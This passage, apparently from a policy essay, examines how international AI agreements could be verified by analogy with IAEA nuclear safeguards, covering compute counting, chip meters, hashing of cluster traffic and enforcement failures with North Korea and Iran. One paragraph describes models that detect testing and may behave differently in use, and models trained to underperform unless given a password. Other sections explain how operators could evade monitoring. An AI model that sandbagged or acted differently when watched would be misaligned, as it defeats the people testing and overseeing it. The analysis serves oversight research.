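Nuclear accounting cannot detect this kind of theft, because copying a model leaves the original in place and the opening and closing stocks still match. Proving that a model has been destroyed is equally hard, because developers save many copies during normal training. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A state therefore cannot give up a model the way it can hand over plutonium for inspectors to weigh.

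A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training a new model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early and very small distilled model, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, the earlier example would need about 870 chips. The saving may be smaller for frontier models, because they have a much wider range of abilities to copy. Distillation can't produce the first model of its kind, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it does help followers catch up. A limit on the leaders' chips therefore protects others for less time.

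That time is already short. Some companies publish their models' weights, which others can then download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a combined index of tests 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

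These are gaps between test scores, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gaps are also weak evidence of what a small group could train by itself, because Moonshot is a well-funded developer that chose to publish its work. Still, the lag shows that counting the chips used for training would protect against a dangerous capability for only a few months if developers remained free to release the weights. An agreement would need a separate rule about release, and inspectors could not undo a breach once people had downloaded the files.

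### Capability by degrees, chips for everyone

AI Frontiers also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a state either has or does not have. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner. AI's usefulness grows with its quality, as with aircraft or engines, so a model slightly better than last year's is slightly more useful.

This is why the IAEA can define its task as catching the loss of one significant quantity, while an AI body has no such natural unit. Nothing in particular happens at 10^26 operations. A country that exceeded the limit by a tenth would gain little, so inspectors could tolerate small errors. But negotiators would have no obvious place to set the limit, and every government would have a reason to argue for a different one. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception, if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage.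 OpenAI has this prospect in mind when it asks for limits on capability. If OpenAI is right, the last step before the breakthrough would matter far more than the earlier ones.

The other difficulty is that so many people need the chips. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its usual fuel cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment. AI has no comparable low-grade chip for civilian use. OpenAI runs its research on the same fleet of chips that serves about a billion users, and a rack serving customers in the afternoon could be used to train a new model overnight.

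Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, and estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. If the stock ended the year at 15 million H100-equivalents, it grew by about 27,000 a day, nearly enough for the example's training run. An inspectorate would have to track that growth while disrupting ordinary business as little as possible.

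### Why compute is still the best handle

Despite these weaknesses, there are few other things to count. Algorithms and training data are as easy to copy as weights. Barnett notes that only a small number of researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might notice if a rival recruited many of them for a secret project. But people are harder to monitor than machines, and AI may soon do much of the researchers' work.

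Testing models directly would be better in principle, since governments care about capability, but it can't be done until there is a model to test. Belfield stresses that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, by which time someone may already have stolen it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. The size of a training run, by contrast, is known before the run begins, and two hostile governments can agree on how to calculate it even if they disagree about the risk. They could then use tests to decide where to set the size limit.

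Counting compute is most useful for slowing frontier AI development, which OpenAI began to ask for in June 2026. New algorithms help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders will probably still need very large clusters, which few companies can build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even a leap in algorithm quality would bring limited gains until developers had enough compute to exploit it. If so, a cap on compute would restrain automated AI research as well as research done by people.

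It is much less useful for keeping an existing capability from spreading. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they are out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands. That is true for a country trying to stay at the frontier, but old chips become more useful to a country that only wants to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability as training methods improve. Gomes mentions an American prosecution over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, which is less than a fifth of what the example requires at first, but more than half of what it requires after training efficiency triples over one year.

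*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the failure shows what a new institution must do differently. Applied to counting chips, this suggests that a count should have an expiry date. The IAEA could spend decades refining its methods for the same 8 kg of plutonium, but an AI body's chip count would be useful only for a limited period. The body would need to agree on rules for inference and the release of weights in that time.

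Several findings would show that the period was ending. Belfield says his case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if algorithms or distributed training improved sharply. The clearest sign would be a model close to the frontier trained from scratch, without distilling a stronger model, on a few hundred chips or on chips spread across many small sites. A small model that matched the frontier through long reasoning on a modest cluster would be nearly as strong a sign.

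The question of scale is the easiest to investigate now. Researchers could repeat the efficiency experiments with runs thousands of times larger, and include better data and the later stages of training. If small clusters gained as much as big ones, the tenfold row of the table would be a fair forecast, and within two years inspectors would be looking for a few hundred chips among many millions.

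## Which inspection methods could work on AI?

Inspectors could start now with public records, satellite images and visits to data centres. Most methods for showing what a data centre's chips are doing exist only as designs. Inspectors could also test models, but the results depend on who does the testing, so they can't settle a dispute as firmly as weighing a container of plutonium can.

### Krawec's 24 tools

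Krawec studied the IAEA's methods to find out which of them would carry over to AI. She took 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for counterparts in two areas, model development and compute. She then assessed four kinds of feasibility:

- technical: how complex the tool would be to build
- institutional: whether governments would have to cooperate, or one party could act alone
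- political: who would be willing and able to use it
- temporal: whether it could start within a year or would take much longer

She takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She examines three tools in detail and rates a public database of open sources as the most feasible. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, leaks and hardware shipping records, and label each entry by country, company, model and equipment. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer. It would also take little time to maintain if the IAEA is a guide, since the agency's analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on their own database.

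Epoch AI has already built something similar for data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Chip owners are evidently much easier to identify from public sources than chip locations, although Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

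Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add summaries of compute use, incidents, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She thinks companies might agree in order to avoid stricter laws.

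A developer that had broken a rule could leave the violation out of a voluntary report. Voluntary reports to the IAEA supplement compulsory ones, and inspectors can compare the two. AI inspectors would have little compulsory information to compare them with.

Krawec gives a low rating to her third case, a hardware inventory for each data centre. The operator would confidentially submit a list of its chips, other processors, servers, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. This is technically simple, but Krawec thinks it would first require a central body with the power to demand the lists.

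That may be too pessimistic. The IAEA gets its inventories from governments, which have legal power over the operators, and governments could collect hardware lists the same way before an international body exists. The United States required reports on large computing clusters under a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Krawec rates the tools by how easily someone could introduce them. Rating them by the strength of their evidence would almost reverse the order, because inspectors can check a declared inventory item by item, while a database contains what people happen to publish. She recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the IAEA does. She also recommends starting an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

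### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. To check correctness, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips are in the data centre and are doing what the operator says. To check completeness, they would have to look for undeclared data centres.

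In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated 20 methods as usable by inspectors now, needing only engineering work, needing research, or speculative. The table uses these ratings, except for network taps, which are not among the 20.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Whether the declared chips are there | Changes between visits, and what the chips compute | Layout and security of the site | Usable now |
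| Chip registry | Who has each chip, and where | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier | Size of each owner's fleet | Needs engineering |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Sites of data centres, perhaps military ones | Needs engineering |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI training | When the operator is busy | Usable now for rough checks |
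| Meters in chips | Number of operations performed | Purpose of the operations, and older chips | How much compute a developer uses | Needs research |
| Replaying training records | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Undeclared runs | Weights, data and methods, unless shielded | Needs research |
| Network taps with random checks | What entered and left a cluster | Data that leaves by another route | Potentially everything, unless shielded | Design stage |

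Visits face no technical obstacle, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous coverage. Video could reduce travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection as relatively established, along with live walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The paper suggests that governments could test such methods while enforcing export controls and later use them for an AI agreement.

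Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by copying the key or moving the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, location checks have become a key proposal for catching chip smugglers.

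Registries and location checks don't show what a chip is doing, but a meter inside the chip could at least count its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could manipulate them fairly easily. One proposed design adds 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip. At about 40,000 transistors per circuit, they would total about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip.

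When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had built either design. Development could take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Even the fastest schedule would therefore take five and a half years. If training efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 70 by then.

The owner of a metered chip could also open it and tamper with it. Ansari thinks this risk is manageable, because even a government could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. The meter would need to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, but would not have to be impossible to break. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it would affect every chip.

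Such a flaw can be almost impossible to find. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuit's layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would struggle to detect the change. China and the United States would each have good reason to distrust a meter in the other's chips. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to stop trying to build advanced chips that both countries can trust.

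### Checking a random sample of the work

Cankaya proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. The system would use hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The check would have five steps:

1. Devices on the cables into and out of a group of servers calculate hashes of all the traffic.
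2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into an isolated computer system on the site.
4. Each side's own computers rerun the work and check that it gives the recorded output and follows the rules.
5. A short verdict leaves the site only if both sides' computers agree.

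Random checks can have a high chance of finding forbidden work even if they cover few jobs. Suppose a data centre handles a million jobs a day and 0.1% of them are forbidden. If inspectors check 3,000 jobs at random, or 0.3% of the total, the chance that they pick at least one forbidden job is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. If they recognise only half of the forbidden jobs they see, they need about 6,000 checks for the same chance of recognising at least one.

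The calculation assumes that all the work leaves a trace in the hashes. An operator might run a secret training job and smuggle the model out by radio or on a storage device, so the system also needs guards, sensors and control over who enters the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, aim only to prevent anyone from secretly sending results out through the monitored cables. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

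Checking work by rerunning it would be harder if the computers did not reproduce each result exactly. A mismatch could mean cheating, but it could also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Inspectors would need to learn how often mismatches occur without cheating before they could interpret one, just as the IAEA needs to know a plant's normal measurement error.

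Inspectors could also replay parts of a training run. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals and record the data used in each interval, and the inspectors would repeat some intervals to see whether they got the same weights. This could show that a developer had described a run honestly, but not that it had declared every run. Ansari says current methods are not yet provably secure or practical at the scale of frontier training.

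Power measurements are less intrusive. AI training typically draws a lot of power for a long time, and software has identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using power, network and chip activity. But at that accuracy, false alarms are a problem. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are secret training, and the software misses 5% of the secret jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine or ten of the secret jobs, along with about 50 others.

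Those results also came from operators who were not trying to deceive anyone, but researchers have started to study disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, including some made during training hidden among the ordinary work of serving users. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described the engineers developing verification technology for data centres as a small group.

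### Finding the undeclared ones

Better checks at declared data centres would not find a secret one. The IAEA had the same problem with secret sites in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

Satellites work well for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. An installation with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

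Electricity records would also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one. A 100-kilowatt installation would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The 29,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would draw roughly 30 megawatts, well within the range satellites can detect. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same training would take 2,900 chips drawing about 3 megawatts, which satellites might miss. These estimates apply to clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought the upper end would be difficult to hide.

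A reliable chip registry would make the search for hidden chips much easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to find hidden chips made before the agreement began. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help find them, since a large secret data centre needs staff and suppliers.

### Why a test is not a measurement

Inspectors could know everything about the chips and still not know how dangerous a model was. Arms inspectors can usually answer the equivalent question with a measurement. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off.

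According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), trained experts can independently check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but no comparable method detects an AI model's harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

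A model's test results depend partly on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can break into a type of network once in every 100 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of failing every time and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of getting in. Better instructions, extra tools or a little more training can also bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. Testing can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

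*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector of AI capabilities must be as capable as the party being inspected, whereas someone can count centrifuges without knowing how to build one. This claim is too strong for some tests, since anyone can see whether a model has broken into a computer. But deciding what to try and when to stop takes skill close to the developer's.

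Unlike nuclear material, a model can also behave differently during a test. Some models detect that they are being tested, as their reasoning shows, so their good behaviour may not continue once they are in use. A dishonest developer could train a model to hide an ability from testers. Researchers have built models that perform badly at a task unless the request contains a password. Inspectors with access to the weights could retrain the model to see whether the ability appeared, but the weights are what developers most want to protect.

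Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Comparing hashes of the weights could show this, but not that users had the same tools, instructions and computing time as the testers.

For now, these problems favour rules about compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It uses limits on training compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood. The same difficulty applies to Altman's proposal that developers should make a strong case for human control before training a model.

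### Borrowing from chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University, think the IAEA is the wrong organisation to copy. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analyses 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. These inspectors also relied much more on remote monitoring.

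They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. Its model would be the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with a treaty in force since 1997. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so the OPCW's inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. The chemical industry helped negotiators work out inspection rules to protect its trade secrets. AI companies own most of the relevant data centres, so their cooperation would matter at least as much as the chemical industry's did.

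Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI monitoring network modelled on the one run by the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has 337 facilities worldwide. The treaty organisation's sensors detect vibrations and airborne particles from nuclear explosions, and analysts work out where they came from. The AI network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports, cloud services and, where operators agreed, the activity of the computers themselves. Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the data showed something unusual or a member asked.

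The comparison with nuclear tests has a serious weakness. Shock waves from a large test cross borders, so stations abroad will detect it whether or not the testing country's government cooperates. Data centres send out no such signal, so most of the proposed AI network's information would come from power companies, cloud providers and governments, which could withhold or falsify it.

The design's most distinctive feature is that unusual compute activity would trigger an inspection without any government having to request one. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid accusing a country with a powerful protector, so a system that depends on accusations may never act.

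Automatic triggers would make it harder to shield an ally from inspection, but they would also produce false alarms. If the network checked 1,325 large data centres each week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger about 13 unnecessary inspections a week. If each inspection took five inspectors a week, they would occupy about 65 people, and the OPCW has only about 100 inspectors. Governments would also argue over the threshold, because it would determine in advance whose data centres get inspected.

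Gomes points out that the IAEA's routine inspections don't depend on suspicious findings. The agency schedules them according to the type of plant, how much material it holds and how much passes through. The Uppsala design also includes routine visits. Governments may accept these more easily than an alarm, because a scheduled inspection doesn't suggest that the country has done anything wrong.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify two practical problems for any AI inspectorate. The first is pay, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The second is that its rules would quickly become outdated. AI's capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997.

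### What inspectors would have to see

The more a method reveals about what a data centre is doing, the more it threatens the operator's secrets. A registry shows how many chips a company has, a number competitors may already know roughly. Checking individual computing jobs could expose model weights, training methods and the private conversations of millions of users. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

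Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when they wanted to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning its design. Engineers proposed information barriers, devices that measure an object and display only "yes" or "no". The host feared the device would leak secrets, while the inspectors feared the host had rigged it. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very simple chip.

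Cankaya's design is meant to avoid the need for one. Each side uses its own computers, and glass fibre splitters give both sides a copy of everything that leaves the checking system. A splitter has no electronics, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope. A rigged device could still leak one bit of information through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

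Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its companies to cheat or to steal the other's secrets. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also makes pessimistic assumptions, so that its conclusions hold under difficult conditions. But Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to warn against planning for the worst case. Verification only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, which is easier than making it impossible. A system that could stop every imaginable attack might arrive too late, or be too intrusive for either government to accept.

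If an agreement exempts military data centres, a government can move forbidden work there, much as China can withdraw nuclear material from a civilian plant it has opened to IAEA inspection. If the agreement covers them, each government must allow a rival's equipment into some of its most secret buildings.

Turning the chips off would reveal the least, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models inside. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 post by David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist, concluded that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The post presents newer tools as a way to let the data centres turn back on. Companies that refused to let anyone check their work would then have to weigh protecting their secrets against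 the cost of leaving their chips idle.

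## What happens when a country breaks the rules?

When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA can report it, withdraw its help and suspend the country's membership. Governments decide on any stronger penalty, usually by voting in the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI body that relied on the Council could not punish these two countries, whose companies build most frontier models.

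### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it tells the state to correct it at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. A state that does not comply within a reasonable time can lose the agency's assistance, and the Board can ask for materials and equipment back. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights if the Board recommends it.

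The drafters chose these penalties expecting the agency to supply nuclear material to its members. The penalties matter little to a state that has its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges.

The Statute does not define non-compliance (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023), so Board members have to judge whether a failure is serious enough to count, and they represent governments with allies to protect. They can also delay reporting a breach. The Statute obliges the Board to report, but the Board has treated reporting as a separate decision, and in Iran's latest case it voted to report 15 months after finding the breach.

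The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. A resolution needs nine votes from its 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members, the same five countries that may have nuclear weapons under the NPT, votes against it. The General Assembly cannot overturn a veto. Since 2022, it has had to meet within ten working days of each veto to debate it, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

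VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance with safeguards up to that year.

| Country | First finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | The Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War, and inspectors dismantled its programme |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government had revealed its predecessor's breach, and the Council imposed no penalty |
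| North Korea | 1993 | It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | It had already agreed to give up its programme, and the Council imposed no penalty |
| Iran | 2005 | The Council imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel had bombed the suspected reactor in 2007, and the Council took no action |

Romania and Libya had admitted breaking the rules, and Iraq had just lost a war. Three other governments were still resisting the IAEA, and of these only Iran's faced new UN Security Council sanctions because of the agency's finding of noncompliance.

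### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

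The Board found North Korea non-compliant on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

A year later the Board used one of its few penalties by suspending all technical assistance except medical aid. North Korea resigned from the IAEA three days later. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

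The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice, since it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and the Council did nothing. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea carried out five more by September 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

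The inspectors did their job well, catching North Korea's false declaration within months, more than 13 years before its first nuclear test. Governments had that time to act, and they used some of it well by making the 1994 deal.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the NPT's withdrawal clause as a core weakness, because a state can leave with 90 days' notice. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause to attract members. A country that left would keep its chips and any models it had trained, and it could plan a large training run to start the day its notice expired.

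### Iran

The Council can act when its five permanent members agree, as it did in Iran's first case. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in December. More sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

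On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant again because the country had failed since 2019 to properly explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, DW reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained.

Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The attack would have taken far longer than a day to plan, so the timing does not show that the vote caused it. But the attack interrupted the inspections. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it on the 13th. In November 2026 they still had not seen it and did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

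Inspectors had also lost track of Iran's most dangerous material. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months, although the agency believed more than 200 kg was at one site.

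Access improved for a while. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that the Board then passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

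The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China again opposed the move (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Eight days later the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the work of the experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's 15 members had supported it (Euronews, 2026, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*).

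China had an ally to protect, but its delegate also argued to the General Assembly that the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and two rounds of strikes during negotiations had caused the impasse, Global Issues reported. Iran likewise told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening more attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy also reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the three months before the Board's November meeting.

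The negotiators of the 2015 deal foresaw that a permanent member of the Council might use its veto to protect Iran. They therefore agreed that if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto continued relief but could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

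Russia says the Council's authority over the matter expired that October, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback legally bypassed the veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they rejected.

### Good inspectors and a war

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (Brundage, 2025) during the 2025 strikes. He wrote that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and the chip supply chain, and that governments would have to trust it to report only the facts. He thought the IAEA largely had that access and trust in Iran, where hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling".

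He overstates the agreement a little. Iran called the Board's finding political, and the Board was divided. But the governments mostly disagreed about what to do, and better measurements would not have settled that.

Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI. Most governments would prefer that AI not escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and inspectors could assure each government that the others were taking basic precautions. But he argues that even with inspections, governments would have to work out how to treat a country that rejected the rules. He also thinks the 2025 war might not have happened if the earlier deal had survived, which suggests that inspections work best alongside a bargain that both sides want to keep.

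He also identifies a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

There could also be much less time to respond to a violation involving AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours or less, though he stresses that nobody knows. Even ordinary training is faster than the Board, which took 454 days to report Iran after finding it in breach. The 100-day training run in the earlier example could be completed four times in that period.

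Another difficulty is that information given to inspectors could help an attacker. Iran has pressed the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A list of a country's largest data centres would be similarly sensitive. Governments that expected sabotage or air strikes might refuse to supply one, even if they did not intend to cheat.

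### Has the IAEA failed?

Critics of the AI comparison have argued that the IAEA is a poor model because it has already failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting non-compliance, but he does not list stopping a state once it has been caught.

The best evidence for the defence is how few countries have built nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are the only countries known to have built their first bomb since the NPT took effect in 1970, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Of the four, only North Korea worked on a bomb while it was a member of the treaty.

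It is hard to know how much the agency contributed to this. Many countries never wanted a bomb or could not afford one, and they were the easiest to persuade to join the NPT. Others relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw support. Export controls also made the equipment needed for a bomb harder to buy.

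Inspections probably helped by making it risky to use a civilian plant for a weapons programme. A government that wants a bomb has to build secret facilities, which takes longer and gives foreign intelligence agencies more to find. To measure the effect, a historian would need records of what governments considered and rejected, and few governments have published them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the IAEA as strong on accountability, because inspectors can measure physical evidence, but strained in its ability to correct a breach. The cases above support both ratings. The agency exposed North Korea in 1993 and documented the problem in Iran for two decades, but it could not make either government comply, and its founders never gave it the means to do so.

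### When the leading members break the rules

The nuclear system has mostly had to deal with countries that wanted to join the nuclear powers. It has not had to punish any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states for making bombs, because the NPT permits them to do so and their voluntary offer agreements leave weapons work outside inspection. An AI agreement that limited the most capable models would have to restrain the countries that lead in AI. If the United States or China broke it, that country could veto any Security Council response.

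No government has a veto on the IAEA's Board, which adopted resolutions on Iran in 2025 and 2026 although China and Russia opposed them. An AI body with the same voting rules could publicly find that the United States or China had broken an agreement, even if that country objected. Such a finding would matter more than one about nuclear weapons, because AI companies want foreign customers. The European Union could exclude the offending company's models from its market without the Security Council's approval. Exclusion would do less to restrain a military project, or a company that used its best model only for its own research.

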